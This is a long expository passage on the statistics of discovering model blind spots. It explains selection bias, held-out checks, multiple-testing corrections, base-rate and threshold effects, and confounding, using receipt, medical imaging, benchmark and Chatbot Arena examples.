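In this example, the worst of the 200 groups has an error rate of 42% on average, and the best about 3%. On 30 new examples from either group, the model's error rate would average 20%. Larger groups reduce the exaggeration. With 300 examples in each, the worst group's error rate would average between 26% and 27%.

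*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same effect inflates most summaries of how unequal a model's performance is. One such summary is the observed variance of scores across groups, which on average equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the group scores. In the example, the true variance is zero, but the observed error rates would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Lum and colleagues subtract the excess, and make a further correction when they use resampling to calculate the uncertainty. When they tested this on predictions of income from census records, the uncorrected summaries indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

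Repantis and colleagues found a large difference in error rate that shrank sharply on new data. They split 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, into two halves and checked 34 properties on the first half. Twenty of the properties were associated with a difference in error rate of at least 10 points. The largest difference was for a high density of names and similar phrases, where the error rate was 36 points lower than elsewhere. On the second half, it was 5 points lower. One would expect such a drop after picking the largest of many differences, though Repantis and colleagues rightly say it doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

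### Using the same errors twice

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model did no worse on the group. The usual calculation assumes that someone chose the group before seeing the errors, but many slice discovery methods use the errors to choose the group.

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, entirely at random, and an algorithm returns a slice containing 15 of the errors and five correct answers. In a binomial test with an error rate of 20%, the probability of 15 or more errors in 20 examples is less than one in five million. But the algorithm was searching for errors, so the p-value only measures how well it collected them.

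The problem affects ordinary clustering too. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes what happens when researchers draw points from a single bell-shaped distribution, divide them into two clusters, and test whether the clusters' averages differ. The p-values are far too small, because the clustering itself separates the averages. For example, cutting a bell curve in the middle puts the low values in one half and the high values in the other, so the averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations.

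Correcting for the number of groups doesn't help here, since nobody can count how many groups a clustering algorithm implicitly considered. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, solve a related problem by comparing the result only with datasets that would have produced the same clusters. But they test for differences in the measurements that formed the clusters, not in error rates. For most slice discovery methods, the practical solution is to check the slice's error rate on new data.

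### The held-out check

Before searching for failing groups, the developer randomly divides the examples into a discovery set for the search and a held-out set for checking what it finds. Related examples, such as X-rays of the same patient or photographs of the same receipt, should stay in the same set. Otherwise a quirk of one receipt could appear in both sets and be mistaken for a wider pattern. An equal split is a reasonable default, but it leaves only about 20 of the 40 handwritten receipts for the check, so the developer may need to collect more.

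After searching the discovery set, the developer writes down the description of the group, any numerical cutoffs, the comparison set and the smallest gap worth reporting. Repantis and colleagues, for example, defined a long question as one longer than the median in the discovery set, and kept that cutoff for the held-out set. If the developer looks at the held-out results and changes "handwritten" to "handwritten in pencil", the held-out set has become part of the search, so the developer needs fresh examples to test the new description.

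Next, a person or program decides which held-out examples fit the description, without seeing the model's answers or scores. Hiding these matters most in borderline cases, where someone who knows the model failed may be more inclined to include the example.

Splitting the data can leave false positives if examples are assigned to groups using the quantity under test. Gao and colleagues clustered half of a dataset, assigned the other half to the nearest clusters, and still found false positives when they tested for differences in the measurements they had used for clustering. For a slice, the quantity under test is the error rate, so it is safe to assign a new photograph by its appearance. But Domino, PlaneSpot and InfEmbed all use the errors to form their clusters, and assigning new examples the same way would again sort the errors into the failing cluster. Assigning them by a plain-language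 description of the cluster avoids this.

The last step is to compute the error rate with an interval that shows its uncertainty. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for small groups. If a model gets all ten examples wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

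(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of examples, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 72% to 100% for 10 errors in 10 examples, and from 25% to 58% for 12 errors in 30.

A blind spot must also have a higher error rate than the comparison set, so the developer needs an interval for the difference between the two rates. Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing many plausible error rates for each group from a beta distribution. For a group with E errors in n examples, the distribution's parameters are 1 + E and 1 + n − E. The developer subtracts each comparison-set draw from a slice draw, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If the model gets 12 of 30 held-out examples wrong in the slice and 60 of 300 in the comparison set, the gap is 20 points and the interval runs from roughly 4 to 38. The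 gap is probably real, but it could be very small or very large.

These calculations assume that the examples are independent. Thirty questions about three passages provide less information than 30 questions about 30 passages, because one hard passage can cause ten errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a statistical model that allowed for such clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tested.

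### Correcting for several tests

A developer who checks five candidate groups on the held-out set is still running five tests. The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of even one false positive below a chosen level, usually 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If the p-value is below this limit, the group's result is significant, and the divisor drops by one for the next p-value. The procedure stops at the first p-value that is not below its limit, and neither that group's result nor any later one is significant.

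The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a looser aim. It controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of reported groups that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the audit. It uses the same ranking but multiplies the chosen rate by the p-value's rank and divides by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and passes every group up to that point. Here are both procedures on five invented groups, at 5%:

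| Group | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Faded ink | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Crumpled | 0.018 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Foreign currency | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Very long | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Under Holm–Bonferroni, the results for handwriting and faded ink are significant, but the result for crumpled receipts is not. The procedure stops there, so foreign currency is not significant either, even though its p-value of 0.021 is below its own limit. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the four groups with the smallest p-values are all significant. *MultipleTesting.com* (Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy, 2021) recommends controlling the false discovery rate in exploratory work, where the aim is to produce hypotheses for further testing.

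In the LongBench example, the property with the 36-point difference had a p-value of 0.008 on the discovery set. Multiplying that by 34, the number of properties tested, gives a corrected p-value of 0.28, which is no longer convincing.

JANUS, the procedure that Repantis and colleagues propose, estimates the share of false findings by randomly reassigning each property's yes and no labels among the examples. This creates "decoys" that can be linked to errors only by chance. If 2 of 100 decoys show a difference above some threshold, about 0.8 of 41 real properties should exceed it by chance. If nine actually exceed it, the estimated false share is 9%. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%, then tests the properties that exceed it on held-out data.

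Repantis and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so that every finding was false. With the LongBench set-up, JANUS selected at least one property in 23% of runs, and the held-out check cut this to 8.5%. Benjamini–Hochberg, the standard method, was safer, at 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate after the check to about 4%. The check requires only a difference of 10 points in the same direction, which chance alone produces about a quarter of the time with 60 held-out questions and a property that half of them have.

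EvalTree tests many nodes of its skill tree but makes no such correction. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave any adjustment to the choice of the accuracy threshold τ. Lowering τ makes false entries rarer, but a user cannot tell what error rate the resulting list has. Their finding that weak nodes generally stayed weak on new questions is better support for the method.

### Guarantees for every group at once

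*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers an alternative that doesn't require setting data aside. The auditor defines a collection of groups in advance, such as every combination of age, sex and race, and gets a bound on the performance gap for each. In large samples, all the bounds are correct at the same time with 95% probability, or whatever level the auditor chooses. The auditor can therefore pick the worst group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

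The method uses the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing examples from the data at random, with replacement. For each simulated sample, a program measures how far every group's gap has moved from its original value, adjusts for group size, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margin for every group. The calculation accounts for overlap between groups because it uses the groups as they are. The collection of groups can be infinite, as long as they have a fairly simple form, such as intervals or rectangles.

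The basic version works poorly for small groups because its margin is proportional to 1/w², where w is the group's share of the data. A 1% group therefore gets a margin 100 times as wide as a 10% group's, while ordinary sampling error would make it only about three times as wide. Cherian and Candès rescale the calculation so that margins vary with group size as ordinary sampling error does, for groups above a chosen size. In one simulation with 400 examples, this raised the share of adequate groups that the method could certify from 1% to 24%. The bounds were still loose in another simulation of the same size, where a group with a true average error of 0.30 got an upper bound of 0.50.

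Cherian and Candès use a stricter guarantee for certifying a group as safe than for flagging it as a problem, because a false certificate can leave a harmful failure in place, while a false flag mostly leads to an unnecessary investigation. For flags, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age where the false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and set the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are false) at 10%. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, and among African-American defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones.

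These guarantees cover only groups in the collection. A cluster from Domino or a description that a language model generates will usually fall outside it. To flag groups from an unlimited collection, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, finding a short list of groups in one part and testing them in the other. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) applies the same principle to clinical trials, where researchers may search freely for patients who respond differently but must correct for the search before reporting a result.

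### What strictness costs

Every safeguard against false blind spots makes it easier to miss real ones. Suppose again that a model's overall error rate is 20%, but that on one group it is truly 40%. The table shows how many errors the group needs to pass a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, after dividing that level by the number of groups tested:

| Groups tested | Examples in the group | Errors needed | Chance of detecting the real failure |
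|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 71% |
| 5 | 30 | 12 | 57% |
| 200 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| 200 | 100 | 36 | 82% |

With 200 groups of 30, the test misses a doubled error rate more than four times in five. When it does detect the failure, the observed rate overstates the true one, because a group with a true rate of 40% is flagged only if its observed rate is at least 50%. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues, their procedure also rarely confirmed gaps of 15 points.

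The groups that suffer most are small, and some of them matter a lot. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups from an analysis can further marginalise already marginalised people. In their census data, some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had just one, which is too few for any statistical method to measure a model's accuracy well.

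The table suggests two remedies. One is to test fewer groups, by using a lenient search to choose five candidates and then running the strict test on them with new data. The other is to collect more examples of a suspected group, which often takes little effort once someone has described it. An unconfirmed gap is not evidence that the group is safe, and if a failure would cause serious harm, it is a good reason to collect more examples.

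### When the metric creates the gap

A gap can pass every test for chance and still say little about how well the model handles the group. The usual culprit is the *base rate*, the share of examples in the group that have the condition the model looks for. A model's accuracy on a group is

sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate),

where specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model gets right. Suppose a skin cancer model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% in every group. Where 2% of lesions are malignant, its accuracy is 94.3%. Where 30% are malignant, its accuracy is 84.5%. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases. Precision, the share of positive calls that are right, changes even more and in the opposite direction, from 20% to 84%.

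Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, present a program that compares a medical imaging model's performance across groups of patients. It offers measures that don't depend on the base rate, including AUC, gives confidence intervals, and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. To limit the number of tests, the program compares each group with one that differs in every defining attribute. For example, it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, but a gap between them could reflect sex alone or age alone.

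Sutariya and Petersen first tried it on a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently mainly because the groups' base rates differed. None of the differences in AUC was significant. This is a good reason not to call the accuracy gaps blind spots, but it doesn't prove that the model ranks lesions equally well in every group, because AUC estimates are imprecise for groups with few malignant lesions and the test used a strict significance level of 1%.

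Their second study shows how AUC can hide an important gap between groups. They trained a model on chest X-rays and tested it on 1,757 images, chosen to include patients with each diagnosis from five racial groups. They focused on the label "No finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. For this label, specificity is the share of sick patients whom the model doesn't label healthy. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but AUC did not. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had also found that specificity differed.

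The explanation lies in the threshold, the score above which the model applies the label. An ROC curve plots the share of true cases that a model detects against its false positive rate, for every possible threshold. A model in use has one threshold, which puts each group at a single *operating point* on its curve. Two groups can have the same curve but sit at different points on it, as in this invented example with a threshold of 0.45:

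| Group | "No finding" scores, sick patients | "No finding" scores, healthy patients | Sick patients labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2 of 4 |

The model scores every healthy patient above every sick one within each group, so AUC is a perfect 1 in both. But all the scores in group B are 0.2 higher, so half of its sick patients get a clean result. In Sutariya and Petersen's model, the curves for white and Black patients were similar, but the same threshold put the two groups at different operating points.

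The operating point is what matters to a patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that labelling a sick person healthy can delay their care, and a good AUC does not prevent that. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of around 20 points in this error between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more sick patients labelled healthy generally had fewer healthy patients labelled sick, a pattern that different operating points would produce.

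The two kinds of gap also need different repairs. If the model ranks patients poorly within a group, it needs to get better at recognising disease in that group. If it ranks them well but its scores are shifted, adjusting the scores or the threshold may be enough. A developer who looked only at AUC wouldn't know that this adjustment was needed.

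## Why a failing group does not show the cause of failure

A performance gap that also appears in held-out data is probably real, but the property that defines the group may not be the cause. Suppose most of the handwritten receipts in the test were photographed at market stalls, where the light is poor. If poor light causes the errors, the model will also misread printed receipts photographed at a stall, and it will make few errors on handwritten ones photographed in a bright office.

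People easily run together three claims about a failing group. Each needs more support than the one above it in this table:

| Claim | In the receipt example | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails more often in the group | It misread 28 of 40 handwritten receipts and 48 of 960 printed ones | Correct scores for both groups |
| The group's defining property predicts failure | It will misread most of the handwritten receipts in the next batch too | A description that people can apply to new examples, and a held-out check |
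| The property causes failure | It would have read most of the 28 if the shops had printed the same text | An experiment, or a comparison that allows for everything else that affects failure and differs between the groups |

For some decisions, it is enough to predict where a model will fail. A company that knows its model usually fails on handwritten receipts can send them to a clerk, whatever the cause. But if the cause is poor light, buying 10,000 more handwritten receipts for training may bring little improvement.

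Evidence that supports only prediction can look causal. GH-ESD, the method by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a description only if errors become more common as objects fit it better. This guards well against chance patterns, but a confounder can produce the same trend. If the busiest stalls have both the messiest writing and the worst light, errors will rise with messiness even if poor light causes all of them.

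Blau, Fariha and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, point out that tools such as DivExplorer find regions where a model behaves unusually without uncovering the causes. They use a standard formula for estimating a causal effect from data that nobody collected by experiment:

effect = E_Z[E(O | T = 1, Z) − E(O | T = 0, Z)].

Here O is 1 if the model fails, T is 1 for handwritten receipts and 0 for printed ones, and Z stands for the confounders, such as light. This means comparing handwritten and printed receipts in the same light, then averaging the differences over all the kinds of light in the data.

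The formula gives the causal effect only under two assumptions. First, Z must include every confounder, so that among receipts with the same Z it is as good as random which ones are handwritten. Second, both kinds of receipt must occur at every value of Z. If all the dim photographs show handwriting, for example, nobody can compare the two kinds in dim light. An analyst can check the second assumption in the data but not the first, because a missing confounder may never have been recorded. For this reason *EvalRx* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for diagnosing model failures, treats a reliable statistical association only as a source of hypotheses. Each hypothesis must name a controlled change and its expected effect.

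### When hard questions explain the gap

Imagine a language model that answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, whatever the topic. A test has 100 questions about dates, of which 80% are hard, and 400 other questions, of which 20% are hard:

| | Hard | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date questions | 32 of 80 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Other questions | 32 of 80 (40%) | 288 of 320 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

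The model scores 30 points lower on questions about dates than on other questions, but the gap disappears when questions of equal difficulty are compared. If the test's writers used dates whenever they wanted a hard problem, difficulty is a confounder, and the same problems would be just as hard on another topic. Testing on held-out questions wouldn't reveal this, because the same writers wrote them and the date questions among them are also mostly hard.

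Allowing for difficulty can even reverse a gap. If the model got 45% of the hard date questions and 95% of the easy ones right, it would be 5 points better on dates at each level but would still score only 55% on them overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Blau and colleagues cite two famous cases. Admissions figures at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a bias against women until analysts looked at each department separately. In a study of kidney stones, the treatment that worked more often on both small and large stones looked worse overall.

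The same table could also come from a test in which dates make the questions hard. To count the days from 27 February to 3 March, a model has to know about leap years, which it doesn't need for counting the pages from 27 to 31. If dates cause failures by making questions harder, comparing only equally hard questions removes the effect that the developer wants to measure. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Finding out requires knowledge of how people wrote the questions, or an experiment that changes the dates and leaves the rest alone.

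Some evidence suggests that a question's content can itself make it hard. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers of thousands of language models, then had another model propose explanations. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one proposal was that questions are harder if the solver has to add up time intervals or convert between units of time. This applied to 6.5% of the test questions, but the 95% interval for its effect included zero, so it may make no difference. Other features, such as needing the result of one step in the next, had clear effects. Editing questions to add or remove the proposed features usually moved accuracy in the expected direction.

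How someone measures difficulty also matters. If a question counts as hard whenever the tested model gets it wrong, every gap will disappear after the adjustment. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) avoids this by scoring each question by the share of *other* models that answer it correctly. Correctness correlated at 0.40 to 0.52 between models, so this measure is rough but usable. But if every current model is bad at dates, date questions will look hard, and the adjustment will hide that shared weakness.

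Bohacek and colleagues list confounding by difficulty as a limitation of Competency Gaps and suggest that future work calibrate for the difficulty of each question. This would help if concepts such as dates only happen to appear in hard questions, but it would hide a real weakness if the dates make the questions hard.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) proposes another way to tell hard questions from gaps in a model's training. It compares how far a model scores below its own average on one exam before and after further training. On a 2020 exam about pressurised-water reactors, the shortfall was 4.2 points for the original model and 6.2 for the strongest adapted version, which the researchers take as a sign of hard questions. On a 2015 exam about boiling-water reactors, it grew from 3.7 points to 10.7. They attribute this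 to missing training material, reasoning that hard questions would have held the original model back too.

That argument is too strong, because a model that starts out weak on everything may do only slightly worse on hard questions than on easy ones. If training raises its accuracy from 40% to 80% on easy questions and from 35% to 45% on hard ones, its shortfall will grow on any paper with more hard questions than usual, even if the training material covered every topic equally.

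### Attributes that occur together

Groups of inputs can differ in more than difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* reports that the tested models averaged 62% on English questions and 48% on questions in Indian languages. The two sets of questions came from different benchmarks, which may differ in subject, difficulty, answer options and translation, so the paper does not attribute the 14-point gap to language.

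Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate two such attributes, the language of a question and the local knowledge it requires. They tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages, using some questions that needed no local knowledge and others about the culture of a particular place. They then converted the results into estimates of ability on a common scale that accounts for question difficulty.

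For Telugu and Nepali, the models' ability on general questions was 1.22 units lower in the local language than in English, but on local questions it was only 0.27 units lower. If a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question in English, a drop of 1.22 units reduces that chance to 23%, and a drop of 0.27 units to 43%.

The models do worse on questions about Nepal when asked in Nepali, but they do worse in Nepali in general, and by a larger amount. The gap on local questions therefore doesn't show that the models have worse access to knowledge about Nepal in Nepali. Subtracting the general gap from the local one leaves an advantage of 0.95 units for the local language. This adjusted difference favored the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language, including many where the models had done worse on local questions in the local language.

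The design leaves translation as a confounder. Translators put the general questions into the other languages from an English test, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English from tests in those languages. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower the local-language scores on general questions and the English scores on local ones. Both effects would inflate the apparent advantage. Native speakers removed poor English translations, which reduces the risk.

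The analysis also assumes that a question is equally hard in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, the figure was 31.8%.

### Wrong labels and graders

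A model can also score badly on a group because the answer key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined questions from the MMLU benchmark and found many errors in some subjects. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th among the models tested on all the virology questions in the sample, but first on the virology questions without errors.

If the answer key is wrong for 30% of the virology questions, a model that gives the true answer 95% of the time will score about 67% on them. The low score will recur on new questions from the same source, so "virology" does predict failure. But more training in virology won't help, because the fault is in the key.

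Of the leading explanations for difficulty that Cui and colleagues report for GSM8K, flawed reference answers had the largest effect, at 3.7 units, enough to reduce an even chance of success to about 2%. The estimate rests on very few questions, since only 1% of those in the test set had the flaw. When difficulty scores are based on models' mistakes, a question with a wrong answer key appears extremely hard, so adjusting for difficulty would hide the flaw.

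Grouping errors by their origin in the training data doesn't remove this problem. InfEmbed looks for errors that are "wrong for the same reason", but the shared reason in its slice of technology news may have been bad labels.

### The voters in Chatbot Arena

People who judge answers can create the same kind of false weakness. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request and vote for the better of two language models' answers. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to organise these requests into a tree of skills. At every node they ranked 64 models by Elo score, a rating that rises when a model wins comparisons. They looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low.

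One such node had the description "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". Two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 there, though the latter two were among the strongest models of 2023. This seemed to show that GPT-4 handled sensitive subjects poorly, and a developer might have responded by training it on examples of tactful communication.

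The requests suggested a different explanation. Many of them asked for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that supplied it over models that refused. Zeng and colleagues measured this with OpenAI's automatic moderation tool:

| | All of Chatbot Arena | This node |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the tool flagged as toxic | 4.72% | 19.50% |
| Comparisons that the toxic answer won | 50.89% | 86.84% |
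| Comparisons that the toxic answer won or tied | 71.98% | 97.37% |

The bottom two rows cover only comparisons in which the tool flagged one answer and not the other. The tool tends to miss toxic text, so the true shares of toxic requests are probably higher. The node's percentages exactly match 33 and 37 out of 38, so they may be based on only 38 comparisons. Even then, the 95% Wilson interval for 33 out of 38 is 73% to 94%, well above the 50.89% for the whole site.

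More votes from the same people would probably have reproduced GPT-4's low ranking. But the ranking seems to have come from what those voters rewarded, and a developer who trained GPT-4 to win their votes would have taught it to comply with toxic requests. The evidence for this explanation is strong but observational. The obvious test would be to rank the models again using only the four fifths of the node's requests that the tool didn't flag as toxic.

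Whether the voters were wrong depends on what the ranking is for. Zeng and colleagues call this a flaw in the evaluation because the votes conflict with the values developers aim for. Someone looking for a model that never refuses would find the same votes informative.

### Unrepresentative data and reading only the failures

The way examples enter an evaluation set can create a gap in accuracy between groups even if every label is right. Say the receipt model correctly reads 90% of handwritten receipts and 90% of printed ones. The company picks its printed examples at random but gets many of the handwritten ones from customer complaints. Of every 1,000 handwritten receipts, 45 of the 900 that the model read correctly might end up in the test, along with 45 of the 100 that it misread. Its accuracy on handwritten receipts in the test is then 50%. A check on held-out receipts will also show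 about 50%, because the company collected them in the same way.

Benchmark makers can cause a milder version of this problem when they drop easy questions to keep a test challenging. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six models got the same 58.8% of the theory questions right, but only 25.3% of the questions about applying the theory to a case. Removing every question that all six got right would raise the share of case questions from about 42% to 56%. The paper warns that choosing questions by models' results can change the spread of difficulty.

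Reading only a model's mistakes is an extreme form of selection. In the original receipt test, 96% of the receipts were printed, and the model misread only 5% of those. But printed receipts still accounted for 48 of the 76 mistakes, so someone who read only the mistakes might decide that print was the main problem. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people can mistake features that successes and failures share for the root cause.

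*TACRED Revisited* (2020) shows a better procedure. TACRED is a test in which a model decides how two things named in a sentence are related. The researchers suspected that other names of the same type distracted the models. They collected every sentence with such a name, including those that a model got right, and checked whether the error rate was above average. They then tested the suspected cause by rewriting the sentences.

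If selection depends on both the group and the outcome, it can also distort the model itself. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, simulated this with two groups, in which some people had a condition the model had to predict. In both groups, their sampling kept 80% of the people without the condition, but it kept 50% of those with the condition in one group and 25% in the other. Someone with a true risk of 50% would then appear to have a risk of 38% or 24%, depending on the group.

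A model that learned these risks perfectly would look accurate on the selected data but would be wrong about the full population, especially for one group. No analysis of the selected data alone could reveal the problem. Pfohl and colleagues stress that one has to know or assume how the selection worked.

### Why even the best predictor can be unequal

Performance can differ between groups even when the data are representative, the labels are correct and nobody could improve the model. Suppose a blood test has two possible readings, and 10% of people with a low reading have a disease, compared with 60% of people with a raised reading. The best prediction from the reading alone is "healthy" for a low reading, which is right 90% of the time, and "ill" for a raised one, which is right 60% of the time.

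Accuracy is 84% in a town where 80% of people have low readings and 66% in a town where only 20% do. The 18-point gap arises because more people in the second town have readings that leave their condition uncertain.

Pfohl and colleagues call a predictor optimal if it gives the true probability of the outcome given the information it receives. They use causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to work out when optimal predictors will perform unequally across groups. In some graphs the inputs cause the outcome, as when smoking leads to disease, and in others the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease changes an X-ray. Unmeasured factors that vary between groups affect the inputs or the outcome, but group membership itself is not treated as a direct cause of either.

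The two towns are an example of *covariate shift*. The mix of inputs differs between the groups, but people with the same inputs have the same risk in both. Comparing people with the same inputs therefore removes the gap.

Under *label shift*, the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both. In the earlier skin cancer example, label shift alone caused the accuracy gap, since 2% of lesions were malignant in one group and 30% in another. Comparing lesions with the same true diagnosis removes that gap.

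But label shift also means that the same image implies different risks in different groups. If an image is ten times as likely to come from a malignant lesion as from a benign one, the chance of cancer is about 17% in the low-risk group and 81% in the high-risk group. An optimal predictor that is given the group should therefore assign the image a different risk in each. Its sensitivity and specificity will generally differ between the groups, even though it is a better model than one that ignores the group.

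The table includes two further kinds of difference and shows which comparisons are guaranteed to remove the gap:

| Situation | What differs between groups | For any model that isn't told the group | For an optimal model that is told the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | Compare equal inputs | Compare equal inputs or equal risk scores |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Compare equal outcomes | Compare equal risk scores |
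| Outcome shift | The risk that the same inputs imply | None of these | Compare equal risk scores |
| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows in the inputs | None of these | Compare equal risk scores |

Risk scores work in the right-hand column because an optimal predictor that is given the group predicts the risk correctly in each group, so a score of 30% means a 30% chance of the outcome in every group. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal average performance in any of the four situations.

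### A weighted comparison

To measure how much of a gap such a difference explains, Pfohl and colleagues compare the group with a reweighted version of the whole population:

T_a = E[m | A = a] − M_a.

The per-example score is m, and E[m | A = a] is its average in group a. M_a is the average of m over the whole population, weighted so that a chosen variable V has the same distribution as in group a. V might be the inputs, the true outcome, the risk score or something coarser, such as difficulty. Each example's weight is proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that an example with that value of V belongs to the group.

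For the date questions, V can be difficulty. Half of the 160 hard questions are about dates, so each hard question gets a weight of 1/2. Of the 340 easy ones, 20 are about dates, so each of those gets a weight of 1/17. The hard questions then have a total weight of 80 and the easy ones a total weight of 20, and

M_a = (80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.9) / 100 = 50%.

The model also scores 50% on dates, so T_a is zero. The difference in difficulty accounts for the whole gap, but we can't tell from T_a whether dates caused the difficulty.

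One could instead reweight the date questions to match the whole test. Each easy date question would get a weight of 17 and each hard one a weight of 2, so 20 questions would provide two thirds of the total weight. Pfohl and colleagues chose their weights to avoid such unstable results. The drawback of their choice is that M_a includes the group's own results. If the model got 20% of the hard date questions and 60% of the other hard questions right, it would average 40% on all the hard questions together. Comparing the hard date questions with that average would show a difference of 20 points, although they differ from the other hard questions by 40.

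They tested the method on simulated data, using 50,000 examples to train each model and 20,000 to test it. The results generally matched the theory. For models that weren't given group membership, adjusting for the inputs removed the difference in average loss only under covariate shift or where the groups' inputs barely overlapped. Adjusting for the true outcome removed the difference only under label shift, and only for models that weren't given group membership. This confirms that the calculation works as expected when its assumptions hold, but they had built those assumptions into the data.

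They then used census survey records from California to compare performance across racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. One was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as 20.0% of Hispanic people and 50.4% of white people in the data did. Inputs such as age, education, occupation and working hours explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved the model's predictions only slightly.

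The other task was to predict whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. In this task, the recorded inputs generally didn't explain the differences between groups, and knowing the group improved predictions for nearly all groups. So something relevant to insurance seems to vary between the groups but is missing from the inputs. The analysis can't identify what it is, because nobody knows the true causal graph for these records.

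### Poor fit or a harder population

A T_a of zero does not rule out the model as a cause of the gap. In the blood test example, suppose a badly trained model predicts "healthy" for everyone. It is right for 90% of people with low readings but only 40% of those with raised readings. Its accuracy is 80% in one town and 50% in the other, which widens the gap from 18 points to 30. The model's poor training causes the additional 12 points.

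But the bad model makes the same predictions for the same readings in both towns, so T_a is zero after allowing for the readings, just as it is for the optimal model. So the comparison can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from a population that is harder to predict. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reporting the weighted results alongside ordinary group scores. A badly fitted model can also pass the check that allows for risk scores.

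The comparison is also uninformative if V identifies the group. For example, if V is the full text of a question, it shows whether the question is about dates, so every date question gets a weight of one and every other question a weight of zero. M_a is then the average score on date questions, and T_a is zero whatever causes the failures. This matters particularly for blind spots, since visible properties of the input often define them. An analyst has to choose a coarser V, such as difficulty or length, and the result depends on that choice.

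Several explanations may fit the same failing group. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment about a classifier that is 95% accurate overall but keeps failing on one small group, even after modest retraining. The group's labels may be unreliable, its inputs may have changed since training, the data may lack some relevant context, or the model may represent inputs in a way that merges cases it needs to tell apart.

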